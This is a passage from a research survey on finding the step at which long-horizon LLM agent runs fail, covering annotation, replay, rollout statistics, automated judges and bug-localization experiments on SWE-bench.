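The slip at step 2 did no lasting harm. An annotator could reasonably call step 4 decisive, because correcting it would have given the agent a clean copy of the report, but the agent recovered by finding another copy. Step 5 lowered the chance of success because this agent usually misreads scanned tables, although using the scan was not a mistake, since it was genuine. After step 8 the agent stopped questioning its number, though it could still have corrected it until it submitted the form. A claim that agents usually fail early or late in a run therefore means little without a definition of the step that lost the run.

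### Reading the run

Most often, people read the run and mark the step that lost it. Barke and colleagues' annotators went through each run twice. On the first pass, they marked and described every failure, including those the agent recovered from. On the second, they traced how the failures led to one another and chose the earliest one that the agent never overcame. Annotating the 170 runs took 62.5 hours, or about 22 minutes each.

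For Who&When, three experts divided 184 failed runs among themselves. Each named the agent and step responsible for each failure, explained the choice and noted any doubts, which arose in 15% to 30% of cases. They discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's labels. The work took about 84 hours in total.

Qi and colleagues had three annotators label each run independently and kept the majority answer. The 486 runs were 400 customer-service tasks and 86 much longer software tasks. Agreement on the step, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for software. These figures probably overstate agreement. The team labelled 110 software runs but kept only those on which at least two annotators agreed. The annotators had also seen answers suggested by three language models, which may have drawn them towards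 the same step.

Agreement was lower when annotators had to judge every error. In 50 failed runs from earlier collections, they found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, with a kappa of 0.54. Agents later repaired 62% of the noncritical errors. Annotators agreed even less about what happened to each error (kappa 0.38), and choosing a single responsible step depends on that judgment. Even perfect agreement would not prove that correcting the chosen step would have changed the result, because nobody repeated the runs with that step corrected.

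### Correcting a step and replaying the run

Correction and replay is a direct test of a suspected step. Researchers restore the environment to its state just before the step, substitute a correct action, let the agent continue and grade the result. *REFLECT* uses this procedure to revise its first diagnosis, and *AgenTracer* uses replay to label failed runs automatically. *SIRCA* (2026) has a language model judge whether a proposed repair would have worked, to avoid running the agent again, but this is closer to reading the run than to doing an experiment.

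One successful replay is weak evidence, because an agent's results vary from run to run. If the agent would succeed 40% of the time from that point anyway, a useless correction will seem to work in 40% of replays. A fair test needs many replays with the correction and many without it. The correction must also not reveal too much. For example, telling a coding agent which file contains the bug may help it at several later steps, which makes the corrected step seem more important than it was.

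Naagarajan and Streif used replay without running the agent again. They studied τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline or retail customers and succeeds if the database ends in the right state. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the known correct actions could still produce the right state. Only 66 of 596 failures by Llama-3.1-8B, or 11%, had a step that made success impossible. In the rest, the agent typically stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. Across other agents and benchmarks, the share of failures with such a step ranged from 0% to 87%.

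### Continuing from every point

Rollouts from intermediate states measure how the agent's chance of success changes during a failed run. Let Vₜ be the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from the point just after step t. V₀ is then its ordinary pass rate on the task, and V after the last step of a failed run is zero. The drop at step t is

Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ

A negative drop means the agent's prospects improved. The drops in a failed run add up to V₀, so each can be read as a share of the loss. In the museum run, step 5 accounts for 30 of the 60 points.

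Researchers estimate Vₜ by letting the agent continue many times from the same point and counting the successes. With n independent continuations, the standard error of the estimate is √(Vₜ(1 − Vₜ)/n). A drop is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. The next table assumes chances of success near 50% and a run of 60 steps.

| Continuations per point | Standard error of V (points) | Standard error of a drop (points) | Continuations for the whole run |
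| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 11 | 16 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 6,000 |
| 800 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 48,000 |

Searching for the largest drop makes noise a bigger problem. With 20 continuations at each of 60 points in a run, chance alone would usually produce an apparent drop of more than 30 percentage points somewhere, even if the true success rate never changed.

Shen and colleagues reduced the computation needed by testing some parts of a run more closely than others. Their agent, based on Qwen3.6-27B, fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. To rebuild a failed run, they reran its recorded commands in a fresh environment and discarded the run if the output or files differed from the original, which happened about a quarter of the time. They then let the agent continue eight times from every fifth step, or every tenth after step 50. Where the success rate fell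 by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring points, they tested the steps in between to locate the drop, then raised the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32. This took an average of 331 continuations per failed run, including 55 that only tested steps named by automated judges.

The exact step still remained uncertain. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the step with the largest drop 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. One reason is that many runs lost their chance of success gradually. A single drop made up at least half of the total loss in only 17 of the 47 failed runs. The researchers could more reliably establish a point of no return, after which they were 95% confident at each tested point that the chance of success was below 15%. They found this point, a measured counterpart to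 lock-in, in every run.

Part of a late drop may reflect how few steps the agent had left. Each continuation had only the steps remaining from the original limit of 100, and 31% of continuations ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave the agent the full 100 steps again in ten runs, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its earlier position in six of them.

The size of a drop in V does not show how hard the step is, because V already includes the agent's odds of getting the next step right. Suppose a task has one uncertain step and the agent always gets the others right. If it gets that step right 80% of the time, failing there causes a drop of 80 points. If it gets it right 10% of the time, the drop is only 10 points, and if the step is impossible there is no drop, since V was zero from the start. Rollouts therefore identify where a run lost a chance it had. Shen and colleagues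 took failed runs only from the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent passed in two to six of eight attempts. This excluded the 28 tasks it never passed, where an impossible step could have been the cause.

A sudden drop in the chance of success also doesn't show that a task has a few hard steps. In profile A, where all 50 steps are equally risky, a fatal slip reduces the chance to zero as abruptly as a failure at one of profile B's three hard steps. As with decisive errors, distinguishing the two profiles requires several runs of the same task.

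### How well automated judges find the step

Because human labeling and rollouts are expensive, many researchers ask a language model to name the step. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. On 58 runs by a hand-built team of agents, the best method named the exact step 8.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. When an answer within five steps counted as correct, reading the whole log at once reached 43% accuracy.

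Newer models do much better, but their accuracy is still low on long runs. In the table, the plain judge is the best of seven models in Qi and colleagues' tests and GPT-5 in Barke and colleagues' tests. Run lengths are averages for Qi and medians for Barke.

| Failed runs | Number | Length in steps | Plain judge | Dedicated method | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 126 | 9 | 47% | 48% | Qi and colleagues |
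| Who&When, hand-built team | 58 | 52 | 28% | 22% | Qi and colleagues |
| Customer service | 400 | 29 | 53% | 53% | Qi and colleagues |
| Software, SWE-Bench Pro | 86 | 120 | 17% | 24% | Qi and colleagues |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80% | 83% | Barke and colleagues |
| Mixed tasks from earlier collections | 45 | 10 | 52% | 62% | Barke and colleagues |
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 30% | 43% | Barke and colleagues |
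| Web and file tasks | 44 | 33 | 33% | 36% | Barke and colleagues |

The dedicated methods give the judge less to sort out. AgentRx turns the rules for each tool, any company policy and the earlier events of the run into checks. If an agent reports 11 available T-shirts, for example, AgentRx recounts them from the tool's output. The judge receives a list of failed checks with the evidence for each. TrajDebug accepts an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and what it contradicts. It sets aside errors that the agent fixed with little effort or that had no visible effect, and chooses among the rest. With the same underlying model, TrajDebug raised average accuracy over seven sets of runs from 26% to 34%.

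The step that lost a run is harder to find in long runs partly because there are more steps to choose from. A random guess is right 19% of the time on Who&When's short runs and 4% of the time on its longer ones. The best plain judges were less accurate on the longer runs, but they did more than six times as well as chance there, compared with about two and a half times on the short runs. Evidence can also be far from the error. In the 1,140 failures in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the labelled step came a median of 48 steps before the end. The best existing method found it 13% of the time, and a new one found it 24% of the time.

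A judge may score well because of where the labels fall rather than because it can analyse the run. When no step in a τ-bench failure had put the goal out of reach, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up. On three sets of such runs, a rule that always picked the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time. When they scored only failures where replay had confirmed the step that lost the run, the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how much a judge outperforms the best simple rule of this kind.

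Judges also confuse causes with symptoms. *AgentTrace* (2026) classified 173 errors made by a language-model judge and found that in 47% of them the judge had named the step where the problem surfaced instead of the step that caused it. Shen and colleagues compared the answers of four judges, including GPT-6 Astra, with their own rollouts. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success, and at about two thirds of the steps that the judges named, the chance didn't measurably fall. The second result is imprecise, because with 16 continuations from each side of a step, a real drop of 10 percentage points from around 50% would look like no drop more than a quarter of the time. But noise of that size can't explain why the judges so rarely chose the steps where the rollouts found large drops.

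If the exact step is too hard to identify, a range may be enough. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* predicts a range of consecutive steps, with a guarantee on how often the range will contain the labelled error.

### Error Trace Regression

Another approach compares a failed run with healthy ones. At each step, *Error Trace Regression* estimates the probability that the run is bound to fail. The estimate depends on the step's number and an anomaly score, which measures how far the step departs from those in healthy runs. On household, research and shopping tasks, the method's sensitivity for the root-cause step was 0.81, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own output and 0.23 for judging by the final outcome. The new method also reduced the median distance between the step it identified and the labelled step by 4.1 steps.

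The method's estimates provably converge on the right values as the data grow, but only if the model fairly describes how runs fail. The healthy runs have to cover the normal ways of doing a task, or an unfamiliar but valid approach will look like an error. The step that caused the failure must also stand out. In Shen and colleagues' runs it often looked ordinary, since 81% of the steps with the largest drop only read something, compared with 75% of all steps. Because the step number is a predictor, a model fitted to runs that tend to go wrong early may give misleading results for runs that go wrong late. Sensitivity alone is an incomplete score because it doesn't count the harmless steps the method flags.

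### Hindsight and counterfactuals

Most annotators know that the run failed, and this can make a reasonable decision look like a mistake. Suppose a coding agent has evidence that a bug is 70% likely to be in one file and otherwise in another, and it starts with the first. If the bug is in the second file and the run fails, an annotator may mark that choice as the error. If the bug is in the first file and the run succeeds, the same choice isn't reviewed, because collections of failed runs leave out the successes.

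One safeguard is to hide the outcome and mix in successful runs. Shen and colleagues did this with ten successful runs. A human annotator who didn't know the outcomes marked a mistake in one of the ten, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each marked a mistake in eight. The two models evidently mark a mistake in most runs, whatever the result, though some mistakes in successful runs can be real.

Some runs contain several errors that would each have been enough to cause failure. Suppose the agent in the museum run had also entered its number in thousands when the form asked for single visitors. Correcting only the misread column or only the units would not save the run, so neither error is decisive if everything else stays as it was. Who&When's definition avoids this result by also correcting every later action, but it then assigns the whole failure to the earlier error. A developer who fixed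 only that error would see the run fail again. Rollouts also miss the second fatal error, because it cannot lower a chance of success that is already close to zero. Such cases may be common, since Barke and colleagues counted 295 failures in the 44 web and file runs.

Assuming that the rest of the run goes well also hides how much each correction helps. If every later action were flawless, correcting step 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the museum run would always lead to success, so all four corrections look equally good. When the agent continues the run itself, a second try at step 2 raises the chance of success from 58% to 60%, and a second try at step 4 from 50% to 60%. Retrying step 5 helps most, raising the chance from 20% to 50%, even though the agent had made no mistake there.

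## Do failed runs turn on one step? Evidence from traces

Studies of failed runs often report that a run went wrong at one identifiable step. But if any error is fatal, every failed run has exactly one decisive error, even under profile A, where all 50 steps are equally risky. So finding one decisive step in each failed run isn't evidence that a few hard steps decide long tasks.

Decisive errors would be better evidence if they clustered at certain kinds of step more than the frequency of those steps would explain, or if they recurred at the same point when agents repeated a task. Most studies of traces cover many tasks but include only one run of each, so they can test for clustering but not recurrence.

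### When the decisive error comes

Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Seven models, each in three scaffolds, attempted 89 tasks, and 1,184 of the runs failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each failed run, and two people then read the run and decided the final labels. In the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, and lock-in, the point after which no recovery is observed, came at a median of about step 12. When a visible sign of failure appeared, it came at a median of about step 16.

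In one run, a GPT-5 agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, the agent had settled on the wrong directory, where it wrote every page. It discovered the mistake only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the directory was not in a repository.

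In the typical run, lock-in came one step after the decisive error, so the medians overstate how long runs usually had to recover. In 39% of runs, both came at the same step. But 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

Zhao and colleagues call step 7 surprisingly early because the median failed run had 27 steps. But failed runs are long partly because agents keep working after the fatal error, so it is fairer to compare the timing with the number of steps the task needs. If the hazard is constant and the agent completes the task with probability S, the median fatal error comes at a fraction ln((1 + S)/2) / ln S of the way through the task.

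| Chance of completing the task | Median position of the fatal error |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 49% of the way through |
| 50% | 42% |
| 34% | 37% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 15% |

The agents on Terminal-Bench passed 34% of their runs, and the totals imply that successful runs took about 22 steps on average. If every step carried the same chance of a decisive error, the median decisive error would come just after step 8, close to the observed step 7. A slightly earlier median is expected because the 34% averages over easy and difficult tasks, and errors come earlier on tasks that agents almost always fail. The timing therefore gives no sign that the opening steps are especially risky. It is equally consistent with small slips and with hard steps scattered evenly through the tasks.

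The answer also depends on what counts as an error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs on software, terminal and science tasks. In software runs that contained a mistake, the first one came at a median of step 14, although the median run had only 23 steps. If the risk of a first mistake were the same at every step, the median couldn't fall past the halfway point. But the annotators counted only decisions that changed something, and coding agents usually read for a while before they edit, which makes the first marked mistake come later. Shen and colleagues used restarts that could detect a drop in the chance of success at any step. In failed bug-fixing runs, the largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through, and in 35 of 47 runs it came no later than the first edit.

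Rahman and colleagues also found a median of step 7 for terminal tasks. This doesn't independently confirm the earlier figure, because both teams took runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer.

### Failed runs without a turning point

Zhao and colleagues' procedure assigned a decisive error to every failed run. The annotators in the other study could decline to mark a first mistake in a run, and they often did.

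| | First mistake marked | No mistake marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved | 343 runs | About 800 runs |
| Failed | About 780 runs | 588 runs |

About 43% of the failed runs therefore had no identifiable turning point. The share was 50% for software, 43% for terminal tasks and 28% for science. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually. Such failures are evidence against a strict version of the few-steps view, in which every failure happens at an identifiable hard step.

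It is weaker evidence for small slips than it seems, though. In software and terminal tasks, a failed run belongs to this group only if the annotators labelled every step correct, so they found no series of small mistakes either. The agent may have misread a file, which the definition of a mistake excludes, or missed a requirement that only the hidden tests revealed. It may also have worked sensibly on a task beyond its ability, which would support the view that some tasks are hard as a whole.

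Shen and colleagues got similar answers from readers who didn't know how the runs had ended. A human annotator found no mistake in 7 of 30 failed runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same instructions, found none in 11. Their restarts had shown that most failed runs lost their chance of success gradually, as did 40 of 60 failed runs by a second, weaker agent. Real errors seem to do partial damage, which neither profile A nor profile B allows for.

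Someone asked to name the step that lost a run may name one even when the run ended for another reason. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the faults in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. After noticing an odd ending, they searched the text of the whole Who&When collection for it. In 26 of the 58 runs by the collection's hand-built team of agents, a content filter at the model provider had crashed the agent directing the team. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. For 21 of these 25 runs, the original labels list one of the other agents as the cause of failure. Those agents may well have made real errors, but the labels don't record the crash.

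In 26 of the 95 runs, or 27%, Wang and colleagues recorded a second fault that was unrelated to the first and also contributed to the failure. These double faults do little to support the many-small-slips explanation, because a few hard steps would produce nearly as many. If an agent kept working after a fatal error with its odds of error unchanged, 30% of failed runs would contain a second fatal error under profile A and 23% under profile B.

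### Mistakes that follow mistakes

The labels from Rahman and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the idea that slips are independent. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% of the time in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%, roughly 11 to 14 times as high.

One reason is that many of these mistakes were consequences of earlier ones. A language model classified each mistake as either new or caused by a previous mistake. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run but only 39% in the last third. For example, an agent that has misunderstood a bug will write a bad fix and then a bad test for it, and an annotator will count several wrong steps that all came from the same misunderstanding.

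Differences between tasks could also produce the pattern, even if no mistake caused another. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of steps in nine runs out of ten, and on half of the steps in the tenth because the task is too hard for it. Across all runs, a step would be wrong 37% of the time after a wrong step and 4.6% of the time after a correct one, a ratio of about eight. *Disentangling Task Difficulty* raises the same concern about programs that predict failure.

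A program that predicts when agents will fail may only have learned to recognise hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore tests predictors on repeated attempts by the same model at the same task.

The counts allow a rough estimate of how the error rate changes after a run's first mistake. Terminal agents made their first mistake at a rate of about 2% per step. The 5.3% figure is higher because it includes runs that already contained a mistake, and in those runs even a correct step must have been followed by a wrong one well over 10% of the time. A single, constant error rate can't explain this difference, but the counts don't show whether earlier mistakes led to later ones or whether these tasks were harder from the start.

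### Whether agents recover

After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. The rate was 72% for software runs and 19% for terminal runs, which made up about three quarters of the runs with a mistake.

Agents recovered more often on software tasks than on terminal tasks, even though they overlooked 76% of their first mistakes on the software tasks. Within each kind of task, noticing the mistake changed the recovery rate by no more than two percentage points. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to feedback. A failing test exposes an error that the agent's reasoning missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. The terminal tasks offered less feedback of this kind. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of tasks also differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

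If this is right, whether a step is critical depends partly on what comes after it. The same wrong edit could take an agent a few steps to fix in a project with good tests, but make it fail the task in a project without them.

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful terminal runs had recovered from at least one error, while Rahman and colleagues found a marked mistake in only 23% of solved ones. The two teams evidently counted very different things as errors. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but before lock-in, agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. After lock-in, agents gave up quickly in only 18% of failed runs. In another 24%, they mostly kept repairing the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps.

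Failed runs often already contained the information needed to prevent the failure. Wang and colleagues judged that 72% of their failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or plan. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

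They also judged which safeguards could have seen the fault and acted on it:

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs |
| --- | --- |
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored | 74% |
| A written statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

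One language model read the 95 runs and judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to prevent the failure in 35 of them. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have started again with the same fault. That fits persistent difficulty better than chance slips. But nobody tested these judgments by rerunning the agents with the safeguards in place.

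Catching a failure as it happens is harder than explaining it afterwards. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The model was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it caught only 18% of the locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in, which suggests that most decisive errors look like ordinary steps when they happen.

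### What kinds of step go wrong

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause. In 58% of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common cause in this group, at 31% of all failures, was acting on an unchecked assumption. One agent saw a message that the program "sudo" was not installed, concluded that it lacked permission to create a directory, and created it somewhere else. In another 33%, the agent lacked the knowledge or skill, and in the remaining 9% the main cause was the environment.

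Missing knowledge should cause trouble in every run of a task, so those failures fit the view that hard steps or hard tasks are to blame. Unchecked assumptions look more like slips, since an agent might check on its next attempt, though it might also make the same assumption every time. Each system attempted each task only once, so we can't tell from the causes alone which view is right.

Rahman and colleagues found that faults of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes, because many of them followed from earlier mistakes. These figures show which kinds of error start a failure, but not which steps are risky, because almost every step contains both reasoning and an action.

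Language models have trouble finding the first mistake in a failed run, which suggests that these mistakes often don't happen at an easily recognised kind of step. Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges, and the best found the exact step in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time. The best judge reached 63% on the science runs, which were much shorter. Scout, a small model trained on the human labels, did better than these judges, so first mistakes must have some recognisable features.

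The mix of errors also changes during a run. Tool and setup errors fell from 14% of mistakes in the first third to about 3% in the last, while stopping too soon and checking the work badly became problems only late in the run. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar change in errors as tasks get longer in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens web, operating-system, database and robot tasks by inserting steps the agent can't skip or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models.

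Success held steady or fell slowly over the first extensions, then dropped sharply. Under a constant hazard, the largest loss would come at the start. The inserted steps differed, however, so the sharp drop may mean that an extension added something the agents couldn't do, or that every step became harder in the longer task. Either explanation is better supported than equal, independent slips.

A language model then sorted the failures into seven types, and the team concluded that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks lengthen. The memory result follows partly from how the categories are defined, because an agent can't forget an early instruction or exceed its memory in a three-step task. The team also labeled those types as rare in short tasks. A growing share of memory failures would be some evidence that long tasks bring new difficulties, but it wouldn't show whether those difficulties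 are concentrated in a few steps.

Longer runs may also fail more often because difficult tasks take more steps. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which longer runs failed more often overall but less often once the study controlled for task difficulty. That favours the view that runs fail because the task is hard rather than because the run is long, at least when length means the number of steps an agent took.

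### Repeated runs of the same task

The clearest sign of a hard step would be several attempts at one task failing in the same place. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) comes close to testing this with robot tasks divided into stages. When two of the three strongest agents, out of eight tested, failed the same task, their failures fell at the same stage 56% of the time, compared with 31% by chance. In one task, all three put the first of three batteries into a bin and then tipped the robot over on the way to the second. For 47 of 83 tasks, the most common stage of failure was also the same in two test settings.

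Of all the evidence from traces, this most directly supports the view that a few hard parts decide the outcome. But a stage can contain many steps, and a long stage would have more failures even if every step were equally risky. The chance figure accounts for how far into a task agents tend to fail, but not for how long each stage is.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, compares three runs by the same model on the same task to check whether the model fails the same checklist items again and whether it performs a step in one run that it omitted in another. Failures recurred on the same items. If the model omits a step in one run but performs it in another, the omission is a slip, but a step it never performs may be beyond its ability.

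Finding where repeated runs first differ is less useful. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), 60% of first differences came within the first two steps. But *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which covers 100 tasks run ten times each, found that agreement at step 2 was little better than chance at predicting whether the final answer would be right. Two runs can take different routes early on without either route being a mistake.

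Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compared successful and failed runs from 22 models that each attempted 108 tool-using tasks three times. In 515 cases, a model passed a task on some attempts and failed it on others. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in most of the successful runs by models from other families, and measured how closely each run's choice of tools matched the list.

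Successful runs matched it slightly better than failed runs by the same model on the same task. The difference was undetectable halfway through the runs and became clear only near the end. When a model used a tool that wasn't on the list, the chance that its next tool would also be off the list rose by 23 percentage points. Lee concluded that agents gradually drift away from a working approach and that a single early mistake does not decide the outcome.

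The results count against the idea that failed runs usually begin with an unusual choice of tool. They don't rule out another kind of decisive early error, because the measure ignores what the agent does with a tool. An agent that opened the right file and misread it would still match the list until the misreading led it to a tool not on the list. A single hard step near the end would also produce a late difference. Part of the apparent drift could also arise because an agent that needs an unlisted tool will often use it several times in a row.

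A better test would be to mark the decisive error in many failed runs by one agent on one task and count how often the errors occur at the same step. The labels that Zhao and colleagues released would allow a rougher version, since up to 21 combinations of model and scaffold attempted each of their 89 tasks. Hard steps differ between models, so that comparison could miss some of them, but if the errors often occurred at the same step, small slips would be a difficult explanation to defend.

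## Is finding the bug the step that decides coding tasks?

Researchers can rarely tell from traces which steps are critical. Instead, they can pick a step they suspect is critical, give the agent the answer to it, and see how much more often the agent succeeds. Bug fixing suits this test because finding the bug is an obvious candidate. A codebase may contain thousands of files, the fix may change a few lines in one of them, and an agent that never finds those lines seems bound to fail.

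Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports, called issues, from open-source Python projects. The agent gets an issue and the code that still contains the bug, and has to write a patch that passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software developers checked, and SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300.

### How researchers score the search

A typical repair has four stages: reproducing the bug, locating the faulty code, writing a patch and validating it with tests. SWE-bench withholds the tests that expose the bug, so many systems write their own from the issue description, as *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes. Pipeline systems such as Agentless follow a fixed sequence of stages, whereas an agent can return to an earlier stage, for example when a test shows that it has changed the wrong function.

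Fault localization is the search for the faulty code. Researchers score it against the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers accepted, and the score depends heavily on whether they count files or lines. In *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), the best localization tool's top suggestion recovered 81% of the files changed in the reference patches on SWE-bench Verified, but its line ranges covered only 41% of the edits.

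Studies also differ in what they count as finding the bug. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) counted a match only if the agent edited every file, function or block of lines that the reference patch changes. For blocks of lines, it also recorded near misses of up to five lines. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) used a standard that is much easier to meet: the agent only had to open any file in the reference patch.

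### Splitting the fix rate

Let L be the share of runs in which the agent finds the right place, a its fix rate in those runs, and b its fix rate in the others. Then

fix rate = L × a + (1 − L) × b

The last term counts the remaining fixes, which came from runs that missed the reference location. It would be zero if a run had to find that location to fix the bug.

Majgaonkar and colleagues give the counts for an agent called SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. It edited every reference file in 406 of 500 runs and fixed the bug in 307 of those. It also fixed 26 of the other 94:

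0.812 × 0.756 + 0.188 × 0.277 ≈ 0.614 + 0.052 = 0.666

Of its 167 failures, 68 missed at least one reference file and 99 edited them all. Most failures therefore came after the agent had found the right files. The same counts look very different at finer levels:

| What the agent had to match | Runs that matched | Fixed if matched | Fixed if not | Share of all fixes without a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
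| Every file | 81% | 76% | 28% | 8% |
| Every function | 23% | 80% | 63% | 72% |
| Every block of lines, within five lines | 11% | 92% | 64% | 85% |

At the level of lines, 85% of the successful patches count as having missed the bug's location, but most of these agents had found another way to fix it. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that when a model fixed the same SWE-bench Verified bug under at least two experimental conditions, its patches changed different lines in 39% of cases and different files in 12%. One in five reference patches only adds lines, so in those cases there is no faulty line to find.

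### Why the split doesn't show cause

In the file row, SWE-agent fixed 76% of the bugs for which it found the right files, compared with 67% of all bugs. Always finding the right files would probably raise its overall rate to less than 76%, because that figure partly reflects which bugs it managed to locate. An issue that quotes the error message and names the function makes the code easier to find and the fix easier to write.

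Shi and colleagues found direct signs of this. They ran six localization tools, then looked at how often agents fixed the same bugs without seeing the tools' output. On a set of Java bugs, GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 79% of those where one tool had ranked a correct location first and 63% of those where that tool had found no correct location. The tool's output can't have caused this gap. The difference went the same way in all 18 combinations of tool and model.

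An agent may also edit the wrong file because it has misunderstood the bug, and telling it the right file won't necessarily correct the misunderstanding.

For pipelines, though, the simple calculation works fairly well. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Agentless with DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Lite. It fixed 38.1% of bugs when its own search had found a correct range of lines and 1.2% when it hadn't. When the researchers supplied the correct lines for every bug, it fixed 40.3%, close to the 38.1% the calculation would predict. That makes sense if a pipeline can't resume its search once it has started on the patch.

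### Giving the agent the location

Giving a system the bug's true location tests directly whether finding the bug is the deciding step. The table shows how much this hint helped several systems, and its last column gives the net share of failures that the hint removed.

| System | Tasks | Location supplied | Fixed without it | Fixed with it | Failures removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
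| Agentless pipeline | Lite | Lines | 28.0% | 40.3% | 17% |
| KGCompass pipeline | Lite | Lines | 29.3% | 43.0% | 19% |
| ExpeRepair pipeline | Lite | Lines | 32.7% | 39.0% | 9% |
| Three open-weight models as agents | Verified | Files | 44.7% | 52.4% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna as an agent | Verified | Files | 73.4% | 74.2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna as an agent | Verified | Functions or classes | 73.4% | 76.2% | 11% |
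| GPT-5.6 Luna as an agent | Pro | Functions or classes | 50.2% | 53.8% | 7% |

*Beyond Localization* obtained the pipeline results with DeepSeek-V3. KGCompass gained more with GPT-4.1, rising from 18% to 42%. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) tested the open-weight models, and Shi and colleagues tested Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. The 221 bugs they used come from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and typically require changes to several files.

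Finding the code was a serious obstacle for the pipelines, but it accounts for little of Luna's failure. On the log scale used earlier for critical steps, telling Luna the function or class removes about 12% of its failure on SWE-bench Verified, while each hard step in profile B accounts for 32%. Luna's runs took about 12 steps on average, so if every step were equally risky, each would account for about 8%. The comparison is rough because it averages over very different tasks.

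Shi and colleagues ran each task once per condition, so some of the small differences could also be luck. Adding one tool's suggestions changed the result on 39 of Luna's 500 tasks, improving 16 and worsening 23. The 0.8-point gain from the file names could easily be noise.

The open-weight models gained more from the hint, but they may have been able to find the files without it. Al Awad and Ivanov gave each run 30 minutes and counted it as a failure if it hadn't produced a valid patch by then. Knowing the files saved about two and a half minutes on average, which may have allowed some runs to finish in time. With the hint, 230 failures became successes, but 114 successes became failures.

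Luna had little to gain because it was already good at finding the right file. Without help, the three models in the study by Shi and colleagues opened a reference file in 97% to 99% of their SWE-bench Verified runs, and Luna opened one after 1.6 steps on average. Even when a tool suggested only wrong files and Luna began with one of them, it went on to open a correct file in 67% to 88% of cases. So an agent can usually recover from starting in the wrong file.

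Searching for the bug can still take up much of a run, even when it causes few failures. Tamoyan and colleagues found that five models in two scaffolds spent 48% of their turns searching before their first patch. Giving Luna the bug's location cut its token use on SWE-bench Verified by 17% to 27%.

### Wrong place or wrong patch?

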